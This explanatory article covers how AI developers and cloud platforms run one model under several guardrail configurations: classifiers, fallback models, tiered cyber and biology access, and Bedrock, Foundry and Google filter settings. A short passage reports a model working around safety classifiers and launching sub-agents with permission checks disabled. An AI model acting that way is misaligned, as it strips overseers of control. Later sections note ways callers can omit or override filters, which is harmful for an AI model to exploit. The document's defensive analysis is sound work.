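# Running one AI model under several guardrail configurations

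## One model, several guardrail configurations

Before releasing a large AI model to the public, developers train it to decline harmful requests and surround it with other safeguards, such as written instructions, automated filters, limits on what the model can access, and records of who asked for what. A guardrail configuration is the full set of these safeguards in one setting, and a single model often runs under several. Ordinary customers get the general-access configuration. Vetted users may get a permissive configuration, in which the developer has relaxed or removed some safeguards, and testers may get one with hardly any. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply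 for Mythos.

### The layers

Running several configurations is hard, in large part because the layers of a configuration belong to different parties and change at very different speeds.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety training | Developer | Weeks to months |
| System prompt | Developer in its own apps, customer elsewhere | From the next request |
| Classifiers | Developer | About two and a half weeks for one documented retraining; less to move a threshold |
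| Fallback | Developer sets the rule, customer may have to switch it on, and support varies by cloud platform | From the next request, once the platform supports it |
| Tool and network permissions | Whoever operates the environment | Usually at once |
| Logging and monitoring | Developer, plus the customer for its own logs | Slow for retention terms, minutes for acting on an alert |
| Account checks | Developer | At once to withdraw access, longer to vet someone |

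Safety training is slow to change because it shapes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. If a developer keeps its weights private, only that developer can retrain them. Anthropic released successive versions of Fable on June 9, September 1 and November 9, 2026, so a fair guess at the usual wait for new weights is ten to twelve weeks, though a developer in a hurry could presumably release them sooner. But some trained behavior is designed to be adjustable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users, or customers who build on the model, can override. They can do this with a line of instruction, without retraining the model.

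That line usually goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer or the customer places before the user's messages. This layer is easy to add and more effective than it looks. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that with xAI's refusal policy in the system prompt, Grok 4 reasoned explicitly over the policy and refused far more harmful requests. xAI gives separate results for the web version and the API, the interface through which customers' own software calls the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company's report on the models' tests, risks and safeguards, describes a similar effect on its consumer site, claude.ai, where safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A company that calls the same model through the API and writes its own prompt starts without those instructions,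 so its configuration is weaker from the start even though nobody switched off a safeguard.

Classifiers are separate automated systems that flag or block risky requests and answers. For cybersecurity on Fable 5.1, Anthropic runs two in sequence. The first, a probe, screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). Anything the probe flags as cyber-related goes to the second, a trained language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation stops. The developer can also adjust how much the classifiers block. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic describes a "safety margin", an adjustable band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wider margin causes more over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

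Retraining a classifier is quicker than producing a new model. A report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards led the US government to impose export controls on June 12, 2026, and by June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Outsiders can't easily tell when a classifier has changed. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist recounts asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" and being downgraded to a weaker model, then getting a normal answer to the same question soon afterwards. Anthropic may have retuned the classifier in between, or the classifier may be inconsistent, and two attempts are too few to tell which.

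That downgrade is the fallback layer, in which the system passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's June launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. API customers have to request this behavior. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that there is no account-wide switch, and that a flagged call without the setting returns a refusal. Retry buttons and sub-agents often build their own requests, so developers can forget to include the setting there. In June 2026, Anthropic's servers could perform the fallback on the company's own API and on Claude Platform on AWS, but customers using Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry had to build it into their own software. Two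 companies using the same model could therefore give their users different responses to the same question because they bought it through different platforms.

Tool and network permissions limit what a model can do, and they matter most when it works as an agent, running commands and editing files by itself. The customer sets them for its own coding agent, and the developer sets them for a model still in development. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluation, where models may not yet have completed their safety training. Like other guardrails, permissions can fail. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (checks that run before an action) and, very rarely, launching sub-agents with permission checks disabled. These cases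 made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

Logging lets the developer find misuse afterwards, though it rarely stops a request as it happens. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan paired real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that search for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past the safeguards. Customers can't always opt out of the record-keeping this requires. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic for both models. Monitoring can also lead the developer to stop a process while it is running. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, under a rule from August 2026, OpenAI halts a flagged process if its teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

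Account checks determine who gets which configuration. When the June export controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, it suspended everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

### Same weights or different weights

Two configurations can differ in the protections around the model or in the model itself, and you can't tell which from the product names. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so any gap between their scores beyond run-to-run noise must come from the protections. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos in Anthropic's benchmark table on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

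GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a small group of defenders in May 2026, is a variant with extra training rather than the same model under different guardrails. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes it as "primarily trained to be more permissive" on security tasks, so the permissiveness is in the weights. A difference in results between such a variant and the original model could come from the looser protections, the extra training, or both. OpenAI has since announced a GPT‑6 Cyber.

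The most common separately trained variant is the helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Developers use it mainly for testing. For much of its chemical and biological testing of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. The snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, which Anthropic believes did not significantly affect its conclusions. The company added that some weaknesses its testers saw, such as overoptimistic plans and invented figures, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. Removing refusals can apparently change other behavior too, so a helpful-only score is only indirect evidence about the released model.

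Developers' wording blurs the distinction. The same system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one passage and "more permissive safeguards" in another. In tests, it refused malicious coding requests at rates comparable to recent Claude models. Those refusals come from the weights, so "no safeguards" has to mean no extra blocking around the model. Anyone who takes it to mean helpful-only will misread the results.

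### Four contexts

Production, meaning everyday use by customers, needs guardrails that stop serious misuse and allow other requests. When a classifier blocks a harmless request, it wastes somebody's time.

An evaluation of dangerous capabilities aims to find the most a model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the guardrails on a released model can hide this maximum. They list helpful-only models and disabled classifiers among the forms of access for estimating it.

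Red-teaming, in the sense of a deliberate search for ways past the safeguards, needs the safeguards on and as close as possible to what the public meets. Anthropic accordingly invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks they find in Fable, because breaking into a version without the classifiers would reveal nothing about the classifiers. (The term is slippery. The biologists who "red-teamed" Mythos 5.1 used the helpful-only snapshot, and what they were doing was closer to a capability evaluation.)

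Developers need to respond to incidents quickly. A developer that has just learned of a serious jailbreak may accept a week of heavy over-refusal that it would never tolerate in normal production, as long as it can loosen the settings later.

No single setting can do all of this, as the cyber tests of the 5.1 models show. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across every cyber capability evaluation it ran, and on most interfaces the flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. A score for Fable would really have been a score for Opus 4.8, so Anthropic published none. In other tests there is no fallback, so when the model declines, its score drops and the evaluator has measured the refusal rather than its capability. It can also be hard to tell which layer refused. Bricken and colleagues note that a classifier block and the model's own refusal both reach the customer as a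 refusal, and the details that would identify the classifier can be missing.

Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations on Mythos 5.1 as safeguards-off tests, in which the developer disables its classifiers or other protections to measure what the model can do. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 flags for progress in exploiting flaws in a browser engine, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 in a single uninterrupted attempt. That score measures the ability of the model itself, without safeguards. A member of the public using Fable gets roughly Opus 4.8's cyber ability for as long as the safeguards hold, and red-teaming is needed to test whether they do. A developer couldn't safely leave the safeguards off for everyone. Charnock and colleagues worry that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack, and evaluators are a far smaller and better-known group than the public.

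### One request under three configurations

In a hypothetical case, a security engineer at a bank reads about a newly published flaw in a web framework the bank uses. She installs the patch and wants proof that it works, so she asks an AI model to write a program that demonstrates the flaw on a test server. OpenAI has published a very similar example for its three levels of cyber access, which gives a fairly concrete idea of what she would see.

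In the general-access configuration, either a classifier flags the chat or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a version scanner or a write-up of the flaw and its fix. If she had asked only for help fixing the flaw, she would probably have got it. For Fable 5, Anthropic similarly treats repairing already identified flaws as benign and developing exploits as high-risk dual use, which its classifiers aim to block.

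Next, suppose OpenAI has vetted her for trusted access, a program that gives approved people or organizations a permissive configuration. The classifiers now block fewer requests, so the same request gets her the demonstration program with setup notes and mitigations. Even with this access, when the user in OpenAI's example then asks for a test against a live system, the model declines and suggests a way to check for exposure without attacking anything.

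The third configuration is GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a separately trained model that OpenAI pairs with stronger verification and account-level controls. It will also run the live test. OpenAI didn't intend this first preview to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5, so the engineer mainly gains a model that refuses fewer requests.

Her request reads the same whether she works for the bank or is trying to rob it. What separates the two, as Anthropic writes of such work generally, is who is doing it and under what authorization, and a model can't reliably read that off a prompt. The permissive configurations depend on checks made outside the conversation, and those are only as good as the people and systems that keep each configuration where it belongs. For a developer, or a company building on a developer's model, that comes down to some practical questions:

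- Which configurations are worth offering, and what should each one lift?
- How can they run side by side on a cloud platform without a request reaching the wrong one?
- Who gets a permissive configuration, and how do they lose it?
- Which configuration suits a given test, and what should the tester write down about it?
- How far does behavior in one configuration predict behavior in another?
- What has to contain a model while its safeguards are off?
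- How would anyone notice configuration drift, a gap between the configuration someone approved and the one that is running?
- In an emergency, what can change within minutes, and who has the authority to change it?

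## Deciding which configurations to offer and what each one lifts

A single configuration for everyone has to be strict enough for strangers, so it works poorly for penetration testers (people who break into systems with the owner's permission), virologists and others whose ordinary work looks dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both offer several levels of access, though they build them differently. Anthropic also sells a product that runs its permissive model without giving the customer direct access to it and returns only the results. With one of its Opus models, Anthropic tried leaving cybersecurity tasks out of the training.

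### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic never released its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. In April 2026 it gave the model to about fifty organizations that build or maintain critical software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Before giving others access to models of this class, Anthropic planned to develop classifiers that block the most dangerous outputs and refine them on a weaker Opus model, as it explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026). By June it judged the classifiers good enough and released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing members.

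Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. When a classifier fired, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. At launch this happened in under 5% of sessions, and in the rest, according to Anthropic, Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. The rate probably varies widely between users, from someone editing a novel, who might never trigger a classifier, to a vulnerability researcher, who might trigger one all day.

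Splitting the cyber screening into a probe and a second classifier presumably saves money, because the probe reuses numbers the main model has already computed, and the second classifier, a separate model, runs only on what the probe flags. To train the classifiers, Anthropic started with a set of harmful cyber exchanges, then added variants that resembled the jailbreaks it worried about most and attacks that its automated red-teamers had generated. It gave long agentic tasks extra weight because they make widespread abuse possible.

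A classifier also needs a policy to enforce. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, and in July 2026 it published how Fable 5 was meant to treat each.

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
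| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching, incident response | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Searching for vulnerabilities appears in two rows, and which one applies depends on what rival models can do. The policy makes sense, because a flaw that any model can find gives an attacker nothing new, but it must be hard to enforce, because a classifier can't directly determine from a request what other models would find. Anthropic has since adopted a simpler rule, first for Opus 5 and then for Fable 5.1 in September. These models may look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that a software company ships. The reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't.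 Open-source software is an exception, because anybody can download the code.

Mythos lifts these safeguards by domain. In June, Glasswing members got Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's planned program for biologists was the reverse, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. The June launch post refers to the biologists' version both as Fable 5 with safeguards removed and as Mythos 5. "Mythos" has therefore never been the name of a single configuration, and readers can't tell from the name alone which safeguards are off.

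Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* made this more formal with two programs, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Members of the life sciences program use Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research and development, and all other safeguards stay in place. The same division applies to version 5.2, released in November.

On October 6, Anthropic divided the cyber program into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in detail.

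| Level | What it adds | Who can apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General access | Code review, finding flaws in one's own source code, patching, sorting security alerts | Anyone |
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organizations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, building offensive tools, exploit development | Organizations |
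| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations |

Red Team Access covers much of what the July policy called high-risk dual use. In July, Anthropic said it would block such work until it could limit access to people it knew to be acting in good faith. It now tries to do that with tiers backed by identity checks. Some things stay off limits at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical-world damage. July's list of prohibited uses was longer and also included malware development and ways of evading security software. The difference may not mean much, because Anthropic presents the newer list as examples. But allowing "offensive tool development" for red teams suggests that vetted users can now do some of what the July policy prohibited.

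### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI's arrangement of May 2026 looks similar from outside, with GPT‑5.5 for everyone, GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber for verified defenders, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for a small group. At the middle level, as with Mythos, OpenAI uses the same model and sets the classifiers to block fewer requests. Members can analyze malware, reverse-engineer binaries, triage vulnerabilities and check that patches work. The safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment, techniques for hiding or persisting in a system, and attacks on third parties' systems.

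OpenAI trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to permit more than trusted access does. In the bank engineer's case, trusted access was enough to get the demonstration program, but only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber would try it on a live system.

Loosening the classifiers is much quicker than training a variant, but the likely reason to train one is that loosening them can't remove a refusal that comes from the weights. OpenAI recommends the specialized model only to teams that still get refusals on authorized work with trusted access, and it expects this mostly in red-teaming and penetration testing.

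The preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber came about two weeks after GPT‑5.5, so the extra training did not take long. The more lasting burden is a second set of weights, which the developer has to test, protect and replace with each new generation. Neither design protects much against theft. Stolen GPT‑5.5‑Cyber weights would already be permissive, and stolen Fable weights would come without the classifiers, which run separately. The designs differ mainly in upkeep and in how closely test results for one level apply to another.

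OpenAI has kept a separate cyber model, GPT‑6 Cyber, in its next generation, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes it in comparisons with Anthropic's own models.

### A permissive model inside a narrow product

At all the levels described so far, the user can type whatever they like to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs with this direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. If the user receives only a patch or a security alert, the risk is much lower.

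Claude Security applies this idea. A customer selects a code repository, and Mythos scans it and returns a list of findings, each with a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. The customer can't prompt Mythos during the scan, so they have no obvious way to ask it for an exploit. Access to Mythos ends with the scan. If the customer then wants help writing the patch, they open Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where they get whichever models their organization already has, and a person must approve every patch.

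This has let Anthropic offer the permissive model's output far more widely than direct access to the model. In August, when direct access to Mythos 5 was still limited to selected organizations, every Claude Enterprise customer could run Claude Security scans with it. Claude Security has since moved to Mythos 5.1 and then 5.2.

Other companies can build products on the same principle. Anthropic calls a product "constrained" if its customers can neither direct the model nor see the model's raw output. It now accepts applications for constrained products that do defensive work, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model. A security firm can also apply to have its staff use Claude on a client's behalf, as long as the client gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

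The narrowness is also the main drawback. A scanner can't help an analyst take apart a suspicious file or help a red team plan an exercise. Its output can also do harm, because a list of unpatched flaws in somebody else's code would be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, and for this risk, ownership of the code matters more than how little of the model the customer can see. Still, I expect this to be the easiest of the designs to justify for a company that wants to offer one well-defined defensive service, since nobody has to guess a user's intentions from a prompt.

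### Leaving the skill out

All of these designs start with a model that has the dangerous skill and then limit who can use that skill. A developer can also try not to teach the skill. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training.

Leaving material out of training is one of the few options for a developer that publishes its weights. People who download a model run it on their own machines, where the developer can't impose a classifier, a fallback or an account check. This protection also can't be switched off the way a classifier can. But the developer would have to train a stronger version if it wanted to offer one to vetted defenders. An attacker with the weights and suitable data could also presumably teach the model some of the missing material.

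The bigger problem is that much of the ability seems to come from general skill. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strong coding and reasoning. It similarly reports that Mythos-class models, without specific training for the task, did better than specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell.

In a test on open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws about as often as the two Mythos models, in roughly 79% of trials compared with 80% for Mythos 5 and 79% for Mythos 5.1. But it turned them into the most serious kind of exploit only 4 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 17 for Mythos 5.1. These are different models, so the missing training tasks can't account for the whole gap. If the omission did contribute, it reduced exploitation more than discovery, which is what a defender would want. Anthropic still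 put cyber classifiers on Opus 5, which suggests it doesn't consider the omission enough.

### Refuse or fall back

When a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic prefers the second option for Fable and calls it "a far better experience than an outright refusal". This is plausible when the classifier has misjudged a harmless request, because the user still gets an answer, usually a decent one.

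The choice of fallback model is then also a safety decision, because it determines how much help a flagged request can get. By August, Fable was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5 but still sending flagged cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's test results suggest a reason. When given known crashes in a version of Firefox, Opus 5 produced full working exploits in 52.4% of trials, so it would be a poor fallback for a request that a classifier had flagged as a possible attack. Opus 5 also sends its own flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. A developer using fallback therefore has to keep an older model in service and be comfortable with what that model would do for the most malicious person who reaches it.

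pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 rerouted questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic has nonetheless extended this fallback approach to Fable 5's safeguard on the development of frontier language models. That safeguard originally worked differently from the others, but Anthropic later revised the system card to record that it now also triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

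One advantage of a plain refusal is that a professional knows their request was blocked. When GPT‑5.5 flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk, the notice includes a link to the trusted access program. If a weaker model gives a middling answer instead, the user might conclude that the stronger model isn't much good at security work. Telling the user about the fallback, as Anthropic does, partly fixes this, and that notice could also link to the right program. For high-risk requests, I think a refusal with such a link is at least as good as a fallback. Fallback is clearly better for the many harmless requests that a cautious classifier catches.

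### One permissive form or one per domain

Anthropic divides its permissive configurations by domain because professionals rarely need safeguards lifted outside their own field. A vaccine researcher doesn't need help developing exploits, and a penetration tester rarely needs help with virology. A single configuration with every extra safeguard off would be simpler, but dividing by domain confines the damage to one field if an attacker takes over an account or a vetted user turns out to be dishonest.

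Offering several configurations adds complexity. The cyber program alone now covers four models (Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) at three tiers, for twelve combinations, not counting the life-sciences program or the public versions. Somebody has to decide what each combination permits, and ideally test it. Anthropic warns that members may still be blocked from work their tier allows while it refines the safeguards. Separate programs also disadvantage people whose work involves both cybersecurity and biology. For example, a team securing the software that runs a DNA-synthesis machine might trigger the biology classifiers with its questions, even with full cyber access.

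OpenAI's May levels divide a single domain by depth, and Anthropic's October tiers do the same within cybersecurity. Dividing by depth is probably more useful than it looks, because most demand is for the shallower levels. OpenAI says its middle level handles the vast majority of legitimate defensive work, and Anthropic steers even most operators of critical infrastructure to Defense Access, its lowest tier. A developer starting out could reasonably offer one modest step up from general access in each domain, adding a deeper level only when vetted users keep running into blocks.

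### How wide a safety margin

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In cybersecurity, the margin covers much of the low-risk dual-use category and some benign requests.

Biology shows the drawbacks of a very wide margin and how far it can be narrowed. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, a range that thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called sometimes comically broad. Anthropic doesn't really dispute that, but its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while the classifier improved. The company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained it on new data. By August 7, about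 two months after launch, biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results or school biology now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

That trade was plainly good for the large majority of users, who never ask about biology and got the model sooner. Biologists got Opus 4.8 at first, but they lost little compared with a delay because they could have used that model anyway. The trade was probably worst for people who asked an occasional medical question and had no idea why another model had answered it.

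Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards than from Fable 5's. Part of the drop comes from the decision to allow vulnerability searches in source code, so the 60% reflects a more permissive policy as well as a more precise classifier. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5, which is weaker at exploitation than Fable 5, to intervene roughly 85% less often than Fable 5's.

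Anthropic seems to widen the margin as its models get more dangerous. It cited Fable 5.1's greater cyber skill when it chose a wider margin for that model. If other developers do the same, each new generation of models will refuse more harmless work than the last unless its classifiers also become more precise. Anthropic has avoided this so far, since Fable 5.1 flags fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch.

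A wide margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier often reaches only requests that were probably harmless to begin with. According to Anthropic, this happened with the report by Amazon researchers that preceded the June suspension. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

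The report still led to export controls. With a margin, blocking starts some distance short of real danger, but outsiders who hear that someone got past the block can't tell how much of that distance was left. A developer that sets a wide margin should probably say in advance which blocked requests it considers harmless. Anthropic published its four categories only after the controls had been lifted.

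### Who gets left out

Under any system of levels, the developer chooses who gets the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It added that selective access also helps Anthropic and OpenAI make money from their most powerful models. Forrester argued that Mythos had just widened the gap between cybersecurity's haves and have-nots, because using it required both approval and a large budget.

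The early rules made this worse by requiring Glasswing members to keep their findings confidential. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, critics said this risked leaving smaller organizations exposed to attack, and Anthropic then allowed members to share findings under responsible disclosure practices. The change was sensible because a small company gains more from hearing about a flaw in its software than from having the model that found it.

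The laboratories' general answer is that access will widen as their checks improve. OpenAI ties this to better verification of identities and organizations, closer definition of approved uses, and monitoring for misuse, and it gives selected maintainers of open-source projects credits and conditional access to its security tool. Anthropic can point to more concrete changes:

- Individuals, including bug-bounty hunters and independent researchers, can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan.
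- The listed price of the model has fallen by about two thirds, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.
- A $35 million fund gives credits to organizations that secure open-source software.

The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists reasons for turning applicants away. These include work outside the program's defensive purpose, an identity that Anthropic can't confirm, and a legal environment in which someone could compel the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. None of these criteria is based on size, but they can still favor a large company with a compliance department, which will find it easier to prove who it is and what it does.

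For routine defensive work, I think the complaint has been much weaker since October, when freelance researchers became eligible for the same tier as a bank's security team. It is harder to dismiss for the higher tiers. Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models, while each new applicant faces an in-depth review involving the US government. Even a well-regarded independent penetration tester can't apply for Red Team Access without an organization.

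## Setting up separate configurations on a cloud platform

A company that rents a model through a cloud platform can put its own filters around the model and vary them by purpose, though it can't retrain the model or adjust the developer's classifiers. Microsoft offers such filters in Foundry, which includes its Azure OpenAI service, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers them in Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud offers them in the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which has absorbed Vertex AI.

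The platforms call a set of these filters a guardrail or, at Google, a template. This set is only part of a guardrail configuration. For each configuration, the company also has to write a system prompt, choose the model's tools and decide who may call the model.

### What the filters contain and where they attach

| | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | Controls, each with a risk, places to check for it and an action | Content filters, banned topics and words, personal-data rules, checks against source documents | Safety settings for four kinds of harm; Model Armor templates, which add jailbreaks, malicious links and sensitive data |
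| Attaches to | Model deployment, agent or single request | Single request, account or whole organization | Single request or project |
| Can a caller avoid it? | Can't omit it, but can name another guardrail for one request | Yes, unless an administrator enforces it | Yes, though a project minimum can cover requests that name no template |
| Stays on regardless | Core content filters and abuse monitoring, unless Microsoft approves a change | The model's own refusals and any classifiers its developer runs | Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data |

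In Microsoft Foundry, a control might look for violent content or attempts to override the model's instructions. It can check the user's message, the final answer and, for agents, the call to a tool and the tool's reply. It can either label what it finds or label and block it, although agents support only blocking. Each check adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, so an agent that uses all four could respond up to 0.4 seconds later, and more if it calls several tools.

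In Foundry, an agent's guardrail, a feature still in preview, completely replaces the guardrail on its model. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the model's. If a company gives an agent a guardrail without tool controls, Foundry won't scan what passes between the agent and its tools, however carefully the company set up the model deployment.

Foundry's severity levels are easy to get backwards. "Low" flags content of low severity and above, so it blocks the most, while "High" flags only high-severity content. But Microsoft's overview labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", and its setup guide recommends starting strict by choosing higher thresholds. An administrator who follows those labels will loosen the filter while trying to tighten it. Microsoft says the default is Medium for both prompts and answers, which blocks medium- and high-severity content in four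 categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm).

Bedrock's personal-data rules can either reject the whole request or, according to AWS, replace names, phone numbers and similar details with placeholder tags before the request reaches the model. A company can also call a Bedrock guardrail without using a Bedrock model, so it can apply the same filters to models it hosts itself.

Google has two overlapping systems. The first is the safety settings for its Gemini models, in which the caller sets a threshold for each of four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. These filters check only the model's answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, they are off unless the caller sets a threshold, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

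The second, Model Armor, is a paid service that screens both prompts and answers. A request that includes both a Model Armor template and safety settings returns an error, so each application can use only one of the two.

### From draft to production

People need to edit a development configuration freely, but nobody should be able to change a production one by accident. Bedrock separates the two most clearly. Each guardrail has a working draft, and AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version as a snapshot of that draft, which the customer creates once it is satisfied with the settings. Nobody can edit a numbered version afterwards. Each request specifies either a version number or the draft, so a production application that uses the draft will presumably change its behavior whenever somebody edits that draft.

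Foundry applies a newly assigned guardrail immediately, so Microsoft advises testing it on a non-production model or agent first. A company can deploy the same model twice, test the edited guardrail on the second deployment, and, once it works, assign it to the first.

With Model Armor, a company can try a filter on real traffic in inspect-only mode, which logs what the filter catches without blocking it. This is a good way to estimate over-refusal before customers experience it. But inspect-only is also the default when a company connects Model Armor to Gemini from the command line, and blocking takes a second command. A team that forgets the second command will have a filter that appears in the settings and logs what it catches but blocks nothing.

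### Whether a caller can leave the filters out

On Bedrock, the caller normally names a guardrail in the request, so a developer who leaves it out, by accident or on purpose, gets the model without it. Any access policy that permits this fails the security check in *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*, a rule from the monitoring software company Datadog. Since March 2025, an access policy can prevent this with a condition that requires a particular guardrail. Bedrock then rejects requests that name a different one, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025).

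A Foundry deployment always has a guardrail, because Microsoft's default applies if nobody assigns another. The caller can replace it for a single request by naming another guardrail in a header. This is convenient for testing, but it may also let one team's application use a permissive guardrail written for another team. Foundry stores guardrails at the level of the Azure resource, the container that holds a company's deployments. Keeping the permissive ones in a separate resource should therefore prevent production applications from using them. A misspelled guardrail name in the header fails safely, because Foundry returns an error.

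Google lets a company set minimum filters for a project, called floor settings, which apply to Gemini requests that don't specify a template. If a request does specify one, the template overrides the floor. To reduce the risk of a template weakening the filters, Google rejects any template that is less strict than the floor when someone creates or edits it.

Templates that predate the floor are its weak point. An older edition of Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* says they trigger a security finding for customers on the higher tiers of Google's security product. The finding doesn't block the template, so a caller could presumably keep using it to bypass the minimum until someone fixes the template.

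Google and AWS also differ in what happens when a filter can't run. If Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region, Google's platform skips the screening and continues with the request, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. On Bedrock, a caller without permission to use an enforced guardrail gets an error instead of an unfiltered answer. Running unfiltered for a few minutes is probably fine for a chatbot that gives out opening hours. For one that can see account details, an outage is better than unfiltered answers, and a company on Google Cloud would have to write its own software to block requests when screening fails.

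### Minimum settings across an organization

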